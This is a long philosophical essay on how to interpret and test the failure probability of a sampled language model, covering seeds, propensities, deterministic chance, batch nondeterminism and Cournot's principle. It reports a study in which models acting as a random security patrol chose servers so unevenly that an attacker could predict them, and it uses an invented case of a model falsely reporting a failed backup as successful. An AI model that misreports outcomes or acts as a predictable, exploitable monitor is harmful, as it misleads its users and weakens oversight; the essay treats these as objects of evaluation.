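For some prompts, this gives p(x) in one step. If the model may answer only "yes" or "no" and "yes" is false, p(x) is the probability of the token "yes". For long answers, the sum has far too many terms to compute. Each answer is also extremely improbable. If each of its 200 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the answer's probability is about 4 × 10^-20. Testers who found one such failure and computed its probability would learn almost nothing about p(x), because there may be an enormous number of similar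 failures. They therefore have to sample answers, or bound the sum without listing its terms.

Even so, the calculation weakens a common complaint about single-case propensities. According to Suárez, Gillies calls them metaphysical because nobody can observe them. A single toss shows only heads or tails, and a coin with a different propensity could have given the same result. With a language model, the operator can look up the computed probability before the draw. A critic can still reply that a number in a computer's memory is not a tendency until something acts on it. If a fault in the generator made every dart land on the left half of the line, the tokens on the right half would never appear, whatever their computed probabilities. To find such a fault, we would need to inspect the generator or run it many times.

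### The charge of circularity

Rosenthal (2006), in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, argues that Popper never managed to explain propensities without using the idea of probability. The problem is easiest to see by comparing propensities with ordinary dispositions. Sugar is soluble in water, meaning it dissolves when put in water under normal conditions. If a propensity is a similar disposition, we should be able to say what the arrangement that has it does under the right conditions.

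The rate can't simply mean that the arrangement produces a certain frequency when somebody repeats the experiment many times, because the arrangement doesn't have to produce that frequency. A fair die can land on six every time, and for any number of throws, a series of sixes is as probable as any other particular series. Likewise, a prompt with p(x) = 10^-3 can go through 10,000 runs without a failure, although the probability of this is only about one in 22,000. We can say only that the frequency will *probably* be close to 10^-3, which is circular as an explanation of probability. An infinite number of runs would not help, for the same reason that they can't guarantee the frequentist's limit.

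Saying that the arrangement produces the failure itself doesn't help either, since it does so only with a certain probability. Popper sometimes compared propensities to forces or causes, but in a random experiment the outcome with the stronger cause doesn't always occur; it only occurs more often, or with a higher probability. He also described propensities as weights attached to possibilities. Rosenthal objects that this only replaces one word with another if "greater weight" just means "more probable".

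Rosenthal discusses two ways to keep the propensity theory. The first is to accept propensities as basic features of the world that need no definition, but then it is unclear why they follow the rules of probability or have anything to do with frequencies. The second, which he traces to Hugh Mellor and David Lewis, starts from rational belief. If a prompt's propensity to fail is 10^-3, someone who knows this and has no better information should be 0.1% confident that the next answer will be a failure. This describes how we should use a propensity, but Rosenthal finds it obscure how something in nature could determine what we should believe.

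For language models, we know why token probabilities follow the rules of probability. The softmax function makes them positive and makes them add up to 1, and the product formula extends them to whole answers. We also know why frequencies should come close to them, because the program gives each token a piece of the line as long as its probability. The one assumption left to explain is that the dart is equally likely to land on any two pieces of the same length. That assumption still uses the word "likely", so Rosenthal's circularity objection still applies to propensity as a *definition* of probability. The objection is much weaker against the claim that the weights and settings explain why a prompt fails at the rate it does.

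### Humphreys's paradox

Some probabilities are of an earlier event given a later one. A doctor may ask how probable it is that a patient with influenza was exposed to a certain carrier. The exposure may have had a tendency to cause the influenza, but the influenza has no tendency to cause the earlier exposure. Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, argues that such cases make propensities inconsistent with the usual rules of probability. He first published the argument in 1985, with an example about photons that pass through or bounce off a half-silvered mirror.

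The same argument works for a language model, because the model draws its tokens in order. Suppose that an answer can fail only if its first token is "Sure". Write S for the event that the first token is "Sure" and F for a failure later in the same answer. Let the probabilities be:

P(S) = 0.001, P(F | S) = 0.9, P(F | not S) = 0

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives

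P(S | F) = P(F | S) P(S) / [P(F | S) P(S) + P(F | not S) P(not S)] = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0) = 1

If the answer failed, it certainly began with "Sure", so P(S | F) is 1. But the program draws the first token before any later ones exist, so nothing later can change its tendency to draw "Sure". If P(S | F) is the propensity for S given F, it should therefore still be 0.001, which contradicts the value of 1.

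Miller and Christopher McCurdy reply that both events come from one arrangement. On their view, a conditional propensity describes how the arrangement, as it was at the start, tends to produce the two events together. The model tends to produce whole answers, and every failing answer it can produce begins with "Sure". The conditional propensity for "Sure" given failure is therefore 1, which does not imply that a later token affects an earlier one. Gillies holds a long-run version of the same view. Humphreys objects that this view preserves the mathematics but gives up the original idea, because a conditional propensity no longer measures how strongly one event tends to bring about another.

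Suárez concludes instead that propensities and probabilities are different things, so there is no reason why every conditional probability should be a propensity. *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* makes a related distinction between two uses of the notation P(A | B). In one, it is a ratio, the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B. In the other, B is a setup and P(A | B) measures its tendency to produce A. P(B | A) also makes sense as a ratio, but it usually makes no sense to treat A as a setup with a tendency to produce B.

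*The propensity theory* (2007) tries to resolve the paradox using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing an event and bringing it about. An operator of a language model can test this distinction by writing the first token of the answer and letting the model continue. If the operator writes "Sure", the probability of failure rises to 0.9. Changing a later token doesn't affect how the model draws the first one. The probability that the answer starts with "Sure" is therefore P(S | F) = 1 when we observe a failure, but 0.001 when we change the later part of the answer ourselves.

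The paradox hardly affects p(x), which is always the probability of a failing answer given the prompt. It matters when an operator asks which kind of prompt a failure came from. In the mixed case, where the failure probability is 10^-3 for one prompt in 1,000 and zero for the rest, a failure certainly came from one of the dangerous prompts. But that certainty doesn't describe a tendency of the model to receive such prompts. If two kinds of prompt could both have led to the failure, the answer would also depend on how often people send each kind, which can't be learned from the weights.

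### Is p(x) just a frequency over seeds?

A frequentist may object that if p(x) is just the fraction of seeds that lead to failure, calling it a propensity only renames it.

The fraction is enough to predict failures on one prompt, as long as the service draws all seeds equally often. But it is a fraction of *possible* runs, which is not quite a frequency in the frequentist's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that finite frequentism counts actual outcomes, while the older classical theory of Pierre-Simon Laplace and others counts possible ones. Nobody is going to run all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds on a prompt, so the frequentist has to either imagine the runs or explain why the possible seeds should count equally.

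The fraction of failing seeds can also differ from the probability we compute with the product formula. For p(x) around 10^-6, the difference is small, typically about 1.5%, if the generator works well. For a failure with a computed probability of 10^-12, we expect only 0.004 failing seeds among 4.3 billion. Most likely there are none, in which case the model will never fail on that prompt as long as the service uses 32-bit seeds.

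In this example, the frequentist has the better figure for the current service, because its true failure rate on the prompt is zero. But suppose the operator switches to 64-bit seeds, of which there are about 1.8 × 10^19. We would then expect about 18 million failing seeds, even though the weights, temperature and prompt are unchanged. We could have predicted this from the token probabilities, but not from the old fraction alone. We could also use the token probabilities to predict the effect of a different temperature. The propensity reading is useful because under it we look at the features of the model that determine the fraction, and these remain informative when part of the setup changes.

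### Seeds, prompts and the two readings

The propensity and frequency readings are two views of what a probability is, and either one makes sense whether the seed or the prompt varies.

| What varies | Frequency reading | Propensity reading |
|---|---|---|
| The seed, with one fixed prompt | The share of failures when somebody runs the prompt many times with fresh seeds | The tendency of the model, its settings and this prompt to produce a failure |
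| The prompt, with greedy decoding | The share of uses in which people send a prompt that fails | The tendency of whatever supplies the prompts to supply one that fails |

The usual pairing is natural because we know much more about how seeds lead to answers than about how people come up with prompts. The program that draws the tokens is the same every time, and we can calculate its probabilities. Users' prompts depend on their jobs, their moods and the news. An operator can count them but can't calculate the public's propensity to ask a certain question next month.

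A tester who runs one prompt 10,000 times and reports 12 failures has measured a frequency over seeds, without committing to a theory of tendencies. Prompts can come from a mechanism with a well-defined propensity. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, a program generated them at random according to fixed rules. If such a program picks uniformly from a list of a million prompts, one of which makes the model fail under greedy decoding, the program and the model together have a propensity of 10^-6 to produce a failure, even though p(x) is 0 or 1 for every prompt on the list.

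An operator can also use both readings to calculate the average failure rate, R. The share of uses with each prompt, w(x), can be a frequency taken from a log, while p(x) can be a propensity of the model. The operator then has to replace only the w(x) values when users' habits change, and only the p(x) values when the developer retrains the model.

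## Can a model that is deterministic given its seed have a propensity to fail?

If the seed is part of the setup that has the propensity to fail, that propensity is 0 or 1 on every use, and "one in a million" describes only our ignorance of the seed. Philosophers have long argued over the same problem with coins, gases and roulette wheels. It is easier to examine with a language model, because the hidden cause of the outcome is the seed, a number that an operator can record.

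### From a seed to a token

The generator calculates a long series of numbers between 0 and 1 from the seed. Each number, u, determines one token. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes one way to choose the token, called inverse transform sampling. The program puts the vocabulary in a fixed order, adds up the token probabilities in that order and picks the first token at which the running total exceeds u.

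Suppose a backup failed and a user asks the model whether it succeeded. Assume the model can give only three answers, each one token long, with invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Running total | Values of u that pick it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Partly | 0.399 | 0.999 | 0.6 to 0.999 |
| Yes | 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 to 1 |

The model answers "No" when the seed's first number is 0.4172 and falsely answers "Yes" when it is 0.9993. A longer answer uses a new number u for every token. With 32-bit seeds, p(x) = 10^-6 means that about 4,295 seeds produce a failure.

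Which seeds fail depends on arbitrary details of the program. If the programmers had put "Yes" first, its stretch would run from 0 to 0.001, and the seed that gave 0.9993 would lead to "Partly". About one seed in a thousand would still fail, but they would be different seeds.

According to Beckers, the seed can come from the time at which the program runs, the processor time, a number in the source code or a number from another program. If one generator serves many requests in turn, its state at the start of a run takes the place of the seed. That state depends on how many numbers the earlier requests used.

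### One seed for every use

If a programmer writes the seed 42 into the source code and the generator restarts from it for every use, all uses fall in a single column of the grid of prompts and seeds. The model therefore either always fails or never fails on a given prompt.

In the even case, every prompt has a failure probability of 10^-6 under a fresh seed. If users send a billion different prompts equally often and we fix the seed at 42, we expect about 1,000 of those prompts to fail every time and the rest never to fail. The average failure rate is still about one per million, but the deployment now looks like the concentrated case. The same happens in the mixed case, where seed 42 makes about one in a thousand of the million dangerous prompts fail every time, or about 1,000 prompts.

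The two cases still differ. If the programmer changes the seed to 43, the even case gets an almost entirely new list of 1,000 bad prompts, while the list in the concentrated case stays the same. The bad prompts in the even case also have nothing in common, so a user who gets a failure could almost certainly get an acceptable answer by adding a comma, which makes a different prompt.

A fixed seed also makes the failure rate depend on luck when some prompts are very popular. If one prompt accounts for 1% of all uses and fails with seed 42, the service fails on at least 1% of uses, about 10,000 times the rate it would have with fresh seeds. Any particular prompt is unlikely to fail with the chosen seed, but one that does will fail for everyone who sends it until somebody changes the seed.

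### When the model itself tries to choose at random

The sampling program selects each token by a random draw outside the model. A model may itself have to make a random choice in its text, for example when a user asks it to pick a random number. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that models do this badly.

In one test, three of Google's Gemini models acted as a security patrol, with instructions to inspect one of four servers and choose each with equal probability. Each model made this choice in 1,024 separate calls. If a patrol chooses evenly, an attacker who picks one server succeeds 75% of the time. An attacker who knew which server each model inspected least, and picked that one, would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against one model and 99.9% against the other two.

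This comes from the model's probabilities, not from the sampling program. Gu and colleagues also asked models to give a random digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first, and looked at the probabilities for the first token. OLMo3-7B-Think, a small open model, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. Its base version, which had not gone through the later stages of training, gave each digit between about 6% and 14%. The sampling program can draw perfectly from either set of probabilities, but only the base version's are anywhere near even.

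We have to compute a failure probability from the token probabilities or estimate it from repeated runs, not infer it from the model's instructions or its description of its own behavior. If a user asks for a wrong answer in one reply in a thousand, the probability p(x) that the model answers that request wrongly may be far from 10^-3.

Models choose at random much better when they are given a random number. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colors, Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by 7, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, picked purple. This is a deterministic calculation much like inverse transform sampling. Gu and colleagues also let Gemini models write and run their own code to choose at random. The code typically set no seed, yet separate runs kept producing the same results, perhaps because the software that ran the code used a hidden fixed seed. This is a real example of the fixed-seed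 problem, and a person asking for a random choice would probably not look for it there. Telling the models to take a seed from the current time helped, although calls made at nearly the same moment could still give biased results.

### How far the determinism goes

The same prompt and seed guarantee the same answer only if the computation is also the same, and on a busy server it often isn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so a total can depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In the post's demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders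 gave 102 different totals.

A server processes several requests together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. When the batch size changes, the server's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, may add numbers in a different order. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the scores that the model computes for a user's prompt. The server is still deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests always gives the same answers, but a single user doesn't control the other requests.

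Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large open model, Qwen3-235B. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other 8 with "New York City". When the company used kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers with these kernels took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some improvement.

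Greedy decoding therefore makes every p(x) 0 or 1 only if the arithmetic stays the same from run to run. If a judge counted "New York City" as a failure, the Feynman prompt would have failed in 0.8% of these runs, without any random draw. Fixing the output on a real server requires fixing the prompt, the seed and the arithmetic, which depends on the batch.

In a sampled run, a small change in the scores slightly moves the boundaries between the tokens' stretches. The token changes only if u lies between the old boundary and the new one. Over many fresh seeds, a small change in the scores should make little difference to p(x), but it can change the answer for a particular seed.

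The computer is deterministic despite batch effects. Batch size is one more hidden cause of the output, and unlike the seed, it depends on other users' requests at that moment.

### The case against chance in a deterministic machine

In *Quantum Theory and the Schism in Physics* (1982), Popper called determinism and objective probabilities "incompatible". The philosopher David Lewis disagreed with Popper about what chance is, but he also concluded that reconciling chance with determinism "can't be done".

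Loewer's *Determinism and Chance* (2001) explains that, on the propensity theory, if a law guarantees that one situation produces another, the first must have a propensity of 1 to produce the second. The weights, the prompt and a bad seed together guarantee a failure, so on this view they have a propensity of 1 to produce it.

Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues more generally that in a deterministic world, only a function that outputs 0s and 1s can play the role of chance. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, sets out the reasoning to reject it. To apply that reasoning to the backup question from the table, suppose p(x) = 10^-3 and the server has already picked a seed that will lead to "Yes".

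One argument relies on Lewis's *Principal Principle*, the rule that if we know an event's chance, our confidence in the event should match it, unless we have information that bears on the event other than through its chance. Lewis did not count facts about the past or the laws of nature as such information. Someone who knew all of them would know the seed and could calculate that the model will answer "Yes". They should be certain that it will fail, so the chance of failure must be 1, not 10^-3.

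Schaffer also holds that an event has a chance above zero only if it could happen given the same past and laws. With this seed, no run with the same past and laws ends in "No", so the chance of "No" is zero. Finally, he requires the laws and the past to determine the chances. He objects that the laws of a deterministic world determine only what will happen and give no probabilities between zero and one.

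If these arguments succeed, 10^-3 can only be a degree of belief. Loewer finds this hard to accept, because scientists use such probabilities to explain things. The laws of motion in classical physics are deterministic, yet physicists explain why ice melts in warm water by saying that almost all the possible arrangements of the molecules lead to melting. Ignorance of the actual arrangement doesn't explain the melting, and a user's ignorance of the seeds likewise doesn't explain why about 10 out of 10,000 runs of the backup question give the false answer.

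Gallow makes a similar point about casinos in *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance*. A casino with a loaded die can't defend itself by saying that nobody knew the die was loaded. A die is fair or unfair because of how its mass is distributed, whatever anybody believes. Likewise, a model can have a high failure probability on a prompt that nobody has tested.

### Chances at a higher level

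Loewer defends objective chances in a deterministic world by giving up propensities and using Lewis's own theory of laws. On that theory, the laws are part of the summary of the world's history that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with what happens. Loewer argues that the best summary of a world with deterministic physics would include a probability distribution over its possible starting states. The probabilities that follow from this distribution would count as chances by Lewis's standard.

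For the backup question, a complete list of the failing seeds would have about 4.3 million entries. The statement "one seed in a thousand fails" is much shorter and gives an operator most of the information they need. A defender of Schaffer could reply that the list is more exact, and Lewis's theory has no precise rule for weighing exactness against length.

Philosophers disagree about whether Loewer's approach works. Frigg (2008), in *Chance in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, raises two objections to it and concludes that the only way to escape them is to treat the probabilities as epistemic, meaning that they reflect what we know. Briggs, in *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, argues that Lewis's followers would do better to accept deterministic chances, which seem to be common in casinos and evolutionary theory.

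Glynn's solution is to make chance relative to a level of description. Suppose a gardener crosses two pea plants, each with one gene for round peas and one for wrinkled, and one gene for yellow peas and one for green. Mendel's laws give the offspring a 3/16 chance of having round, green peas. If physics is deterministic, the exact state of every particle settles the result in advance, so at the level of physics the chance is 0 or 1. Glynn sees no contradiction, because an event's chance can differ between levels, just as we already accept that it can differ between times. For a language model, the chance of failure would be 10^-3 at the level of prompts and settings, and 0 or 1 at the level of seeds.

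*Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) tries to show that a higher-level probability is more than a measure of ignorance, as a critic might claim it is. The paper calls a history deterministic if, at every moment, the past allows only one continuation. Its example starts with five deterministic histories, each a sequence of exact numerical values, and rounds those values to whole numbers. After rounding, the five histories are identical up to the ninth moment and then diverge. The same rounded past therefore has several possible continuations, although each exact past has only one.

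The answers about Feynman have this structure. The text of 1,000 runs was identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, but the runs that diverged must already have differed in the machine's arithmetic.

List and Pivato also propose a test for whether a probability reflects only ignorance. It does if adding the complete history up to the present, described at the level we are using, makes the probability 0 or 1. In their football example, we may not know who won an old match when we are halfway through a recording of it, but a complete history of football would include the result. That history would not determine who will win tomorrow. An unread answer already in a log is like the recorded match. For an answer the model has not begun to produce, a complete history of all prompts and texts leaves the probability of failure at 10^-3. Adding the seed would make it 0 or 1, but the seed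 is a lower-level fact, and List and Pivato regard mixing such facts into a higher-level probability as a category mistake.

This defense is less convincing for a language model than for a gas. Nobody can record the position of every molecule, but an operator can record a seed and switch between the two levels at will. List and Pivato would say that the obstacle is conceptual and doesn't depend on what we can find out. But they claim that anyone who uses the higher level must stick to it, which doesn't tell an operator when to use it. The level of prompts is the obvious choice for forecasting failures, but the operator needs the seeds to find out why one user got a false answer and the next one didn't.

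### The seed as inadmissible evidence

The argument from the Principal Principle depends on which information we may use. Lewis called information *admissible* if it affects our confidence in an outcome only by changing what we believe about its chance.

For the backup question, the results of 10,000 earlier runs with fresh seeds are admissible. If 50 of them failed, we should become more confident that the next run will fail, but only because we now think p(x) is higher than 10^-3. If an engineer instead calculates that the next run's seed leads to "Yes", her confidence in a failure goes from 0.1% to 100%, while her opinion of p(x) stays the same. This information is inadmissible by Lewis's definition, so the Principal Principle doesn't tell her to stay at 0.1%.

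Lewis would not have accepted this result, because he held that facts about the past are generally admissible, and the seed is a fact about the past once the server has picked it. Glynn replies that Lewis's definition of admissibility and his treatment of the past give different answers when there are chances at several levels. A complete history combined with all the laws gives information about the outcome beyond what it gives about the higher-level chance, so it can't be admissible for that chance. List and Pivato reach a similar result by admitting all past facts at the level in question but none from other levels, which excludes the seed because it does not exist at the level of text.

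Glynn's reply seems right for p(x). A user who knows only the prompt's failure probability should be 0.1% confident that the answer will be false, while the engineer, who knows the seed and the answer it produces, should be certain of it. They still agree about how the model behaves on that prompt and disagree only about this answer.

In practice, a seed is rarely useful as evidence of what the model will answer. Someone who reads it in a log learns nothing about the answer until they calculate it, and for a long answer the obvious way to do that is to run the model. An exception is a service that uses the same seed for everyone. Anyone who has seen a prompt fail on that service has good reason to expect the same failure again, without knowing the seed or calculating anything.

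### Why the rate is stable

Even if chances can exist at a higher level, we still need to explain why the chance is 10^-3 and not some other number. The best-known explanation for roulette wheels and coins is the *method of arbitrary functions*, which Johannes von Kries anticipated and the mathematician Henri Poincaré developed.

Gallow gives the example of a wheel with 36 pockets, alternately black and red. The speed of the spin determines where the wheel stops. As the speed increases, the winning color alternates between black and red, so the speeds that lead to black form many narrow bands between the bands for red. One croupier may spin faster than another, but if each croupier's speeds are spread smoothly over many bands, about half of those speeds lead to black. We don't have to know the exact spread, because almost any smooth one gives nearly the same probability.

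The same reasoning works for seeds if the failing ones are well scattered. Suppose a service uses the current time in whole seconds as the seed, and people send the backup question at all hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, and we expect about 86 failing seeds among them, though the number is usually between 68 and 105. About one seed in a thousand fails at any time of day, so the failure rate is about the same whether most people ask in the morning or in the evening.

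If the failure is rarer, the requests must be spread over a longer time. With p(x) = 10^-6, a failing second occurs on average once every 11.6 days. Most days would have none, and on a day with one, everyone who sent the prompt in that second would get a failure. Over a year, we expect about 32 failing seconds, so the yearly rate should usually be fairly close to one per million.

The scatter comes from the generator, and some generators provide too little. One old method multiplies the seed by 16,807, takes the remainder after dividing by 2,147,483,647, and divides that remainder by 2,147,483,647 to get a fraction. The first numbers from two consecutive seeds then usually differ by only about 0.000008. If the service used this method with the time in seconds as the seed, it would give the false answer to the backup question for about 128 seconds in a row and then not again for about 35 hours.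 The long-run rate would still be one in a thousand, but two people who asked within the same minute would usually either both get the false answer or both avoid it.

The method also fails if the spread of speeds is strange enough. A croupier who spun only at speeds in the black bands would make black certain. Gallow calls this the problem of "all too arbitrary functions", and a fixed seed is an extreme example of it. Poincaré pointed out that, for any continuous spread of speeds, the probability of black approaches 1/2 as the number of pockets increases without limit. Gallow doubts that such limits help, because we want to explain what happens on real wheels at ordinary speeds.

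An account of deterministic chance therefore has to rule out the strange spreads of starting conditions. Some philosophers appeal to the actual or hypothetical frequencies of the starting conditions, and others appeal to the proportion of starting conditions that lead to each result. Others treat the spread as a law of nature. Gallow uses the degrees of belief that a reasonable person would have beforehand. On his account, deterministic chance depends partly on the physical system and partly on our ignorance.

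For a language model, the frequencies of the seeds seem to be enough to determine the failure probability. The operator can look up how the service picks seeds, but nobody can look up how often a gas starts in each state. If the service picks every 32-bit seed equally often and 4.3 million of them fail, the failure rate is 10^-3, regardless of what anyone believes. But this makes the failure probability a property of the model and its source of seeds together. Gallow describes a machine, built by Persi Diaconis and colleagues, that tosses a coin so precisely that it lands with the same side up as when it went in. An ordinary coin tossed by this machine does not have a 50% chance of landing heads. Similarly, a service can fix the seed of a model with p(x) = 10^-3 so that the prompt always fails or never fails, without changing the model's weights.

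### Two interpretations of a sampled model

Beckers discusses whether the seed should count as part of the model when we ask what the model would have answered if the prompt had been different. On the *literal interpretation*, a description of the model includes the random number generator and the seed, so the model is deterministic. On the *idealized interpretation*, the description goes only as far as the token probabilities and treats each token as truly random.

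Suppose the seed comes from the clock, and on Tuesday the model answers "Yes" to the backup question. We want to know what it would most likely have answered to a slightly different wording. On the literal interpretation, Tuesday's seed determines the answer. Wednesday's seed might give a completely different one, although the day has nothing to do with backups. Beckers concludes that the literal interpretation is useful only for one exact implementation. On the idealized interpretation, the result for both days is the model's usual probabilities for the new wording, which we can estimate by running that wording many times.

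He argues that this is also how people intend language models to work. Computer scientists normally treat programs that use random numbers the same way, taking the probabilities as basic and ignoring how the computer produces the numbers.

This is a good argument for describing a model by its p(x), but it doesn't establish that the model has a propensity. Beckers accepts that almost all computers are deterministic, and he developed his nondeterministic models for cases where the probabilities reflect real nondeterminism rather than ignorance. Applying them to a language model therefore assumes the idealization and can't be evidence for it. And even if the designers intended every draw to be random, a service with a fixed seed would still fail every time on about 1,000 of the billion prompts in the even case.

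The seed is sometimes relevant. Ivi Chatzi and colleagues store the random numbers from a run and reuse them with another prompt, so that a difference in the answers can't come from a different draw. Later work by the same group uses this approach to reduce the number of runs needed to compare models. Beckers accepts that the approach is useful for some purposes, but he doesn't accept it as a general account of what a model would have answered.

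The idealized interpretation gives accurate forecasts when a service uses widely spread seeds and its generator scatters the failing seeds among the others. The model, its settings, the prompt and the source of seeds then together have a long-run propensity to fail. Determinism doesn't rule this out, because each repetition uses a new seed. A single-case propensity is harder to defend, because the outcome is settled once the server has picked a seed. We can then give the next answer a failure propensity of 10^-3 only if we accept that chances can exist at the level of prompts even when the seed already determines the outcome.

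## What does one observed failure show on each reading?

Suppose a developer states that a model fails once per million uses, and an operator then finds a failed answer in the log. If the judge was right to count that answer as a failure, it refutes the claim that the model never fails, on every reading of the rate. It doesn't contradict the stated rate, R = 10^-6, because a rate above zero allows failures and makes them almost certain over enough uses.

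If the uses are independent and each fails with probability R, the probability of at least one failure in n uses is 1 - (1 - R)^n. For R = 10^-6, this gives the following values.

| Number of uses | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 |

A failure in the first 100 uses is therefore strong evidence that the true rate is higher, while a failure somewhere in the first million is hardly any evidence.

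The total has to include every operator's uses. Suppose the model fails with probability one in a million on each use. If 10,000 operators each run it 100 times, that is a million uses, and the probability that at least one operator sees a failure is 63%. An operator who sees one may think a one-in-10,000 event has happened, but only because the operators who saw no failure had nothing to report.

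### No log contradicts a limit

For a hypothetical frequentist, the failure rate is the limit that the share of failures approaches in an endless series of uses. The limit depends only on how the series continues, so no finite run of early results can contradict it. Suppose the first million uses all fail, and after that one in every million fails. The share of failures falls to about 0.1% after a billion uses and about two per million after a trillion, and it keeps approaching one per million.

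For the same reason, one failure doesn't refute a failure rate of zero. If an endless series contains only a finite number of failures, the share of failures still approaches zero. On this reading, the failure in the log refutes the claim that the model never fails, but not the claim that its failure rate is zero. For a finite frequentist, who counts only actual uses, it refutes both.

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, made the general point with a coin that lands heads every time. We would soon stop believing that its probability of heads is 1/2, but the throws don't logically contradict that value. A long run of heads has a small but nonzero probability, and an endless series of fair throws should contain such a run somewhere. Repeating the experiment doesn't produce a contradiction either, because several improbable runs can always count as one longer improbable run.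 If ten logs, each covering a million uses, contain 50 failures apiece, a defender of R = 10^-6 can call them a single unlucky stretch of ten million uses.

Popper gave an extreme example of this kind of defense. Someone could claim that all particles move at random, and that the law of gravity seems to hold only because we live in a period when they happen to follow it. Such a period is extremely improbable at any given time, but one will almost certainly occur if the world lasts long enough. The same argument would explain any regularity, so Popper considered it worthless for science. A developer could use it to defend a failure rate of 10^-6 for a model that has failed on every use so far.

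### Treating improbable results as refutations

No finite log strictly contradicts a claim about a long-run propensity either. To test such a claim, a long-run theorist has to adopt a rule for counting very improbable results as refutations.

The oldest such rule is *Cournot's principle*, which *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) states as follows: an event with very small probability is practically certain not to happen. According to *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024), the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot was apparently the first to say explicitly, in 1843, that all the predictive power of probability comes from this principle. Paul Lévy later held that it was the only connection between probability and reality.

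An operator who uses the principle has to decide what counts as very small. Suppose the operator ignores probabilities below one in 1,000. A failure in the first 100 uses then refutes R = 10^-6, because the probability of seeing one was one in 10,000. A failure in the first 10,000 uses, or in the first million, does not refute it.

*Quantum Measure Theory* (2009) points out that every single history of a repeated experiment may be less probable than the events we wanted to exclude, so the principle, taken literally, would exclude whatever happens. It would also exclude almost every long answer from a language model, good or bad, because each is so improbable.

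The operator can avoid this by deciding in advance which result would count against the rate, such as "at least one failure in the first 100 uses". This result covers every possible failing answer, so its probability doesn't shrink as the answers get longer. If it happens, the operator concludes that the stated rate was wrong, not that something impossible has happened. According to *Quantum Measure Theory*, a weaker, "operational" version of the principle has the advantage of fitting how scientists test statistical hypotheses.

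Popper held that only a *reproducible effect* can falsify a theory, so a few stray observations are not enough, however improbable they are. For example, gas molecules could all gather for a moment in one part of their container, but a physicist who saw this could not make it happen again and so could never be sure that it was not a mistake. If a deviation from the predicted frequency returns when others repeat the experiment, Popper would have us give up the stated probability rather than explain the deviation as a series of accidents. The effect has to be testable, but in some cases nobody has to reproduce it. A family of white ravens in the New York zoo would refute "all ravens are black", and if the birds died before a skeptic arrived, witnesses and documents might still settle the matter. By Popper's standard, a well-documented failure can refute "never fails", but it is not enough to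 refute R = 10^-6, even if it occurs in the first 100 uses, because the operator has not shown that the model also fails too often in other series of uses.

The two rules disagree about an early failure. Popper's is safer when the judge may have made a mistake, or when many operators are looking for failures and only those who find one report. But it requires more failures before anyone rejects the rate, which is a serious drawback if the failures are dangerous.

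Both rules leave the threshold for "very improbable" unspecified. Popper argued that the threshold hardly matters when the number of events is large enough, and this is true of a long log. If R = 10^-6, ten billion uses should produce about 10,000 failures. With a threshold of one in 1,000, the operator rejects the rate if the count differs from 10,000 by more than about 3.3%. With a threshold of one in a million, the permitted difference rises only to about 4.9%. A gas has so many molecules that the difference between two such thresholds is too small to measure.

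If R = 10^-6, the expected number of failures in a log of one million uses is one, so one failure does not refute that rate at any sensible threshold. The operator rejects the rate after six failures if the threshold is one in 1,000, but only after ten if it is one in a million. Popper limited his argument to mass phenomena such as gas pressure, and he later doubted whether it extended to other cases as easily as he had thought. In a 1972 note, he welcomed the falsifying rule that Gillies had published the year before as a most important contribution to the problem. Gillies uses such a rule, rather than a definition of probability, to connect probabilities with observations.

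### One prompt, or one prompt and one seed

On the single-case propensity theory, the failure shows that the prompt's own failure probability, p(x), is above zero. It doesn't show how far above, because a failure is possible at any value above zero. It also shows nothing about other prompts, because each is part of a different arrangement with its own propensity. A failure on a question about chemicals, for example, leaves p(x) for a pancake recipe request unchanged.

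Operators will suspect that the model can also fail on other questions about chemicals, and they may well be right. But this inference assumes that the model treats similar prompts in similar ways, which neither the theory nor the failure alone establishes.

For many models, we could have known that p(x) was above zero without seeing a failure. If the operator uses no filter after the softmax function, every text short enough to be an answer has a positive probability on every prompt, including those a judge would count as failures. Nucleus sampling filters out unlikely tokens, so p(x) can be exactly zero. A failure is then more informative, because it shows that every token of the failing answer passed the filter.

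If we take determinism literally and count the seed as part of the arrangement, the failure shows that one pair (x, s) is in the failure set. That pair will fail every time, as long as the arithmetic stays the same. With 32-bit seeds, p(x) must be at least about one in 4.3 billion, because at least one seed leads to failure. The failure doesn't show whether this is the only failing seed or whether all 4.3 billion fail. It also doesn't show how many seeds fail for other prompts.

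Popper's 1934 account of dice helps explain what repeating such a pair can show. He distinguished the *frame conditions*, which stay the same from throw to throw, from the initial conditions, which vary. The frame conditions include the die's shape and the rule that players must shake it well. The initial conditions are the die's exact position and motion as it leaves the box. For a sampled model, the frame conditions are the weights, the settings and the prompt, and the initial condition is the seed.

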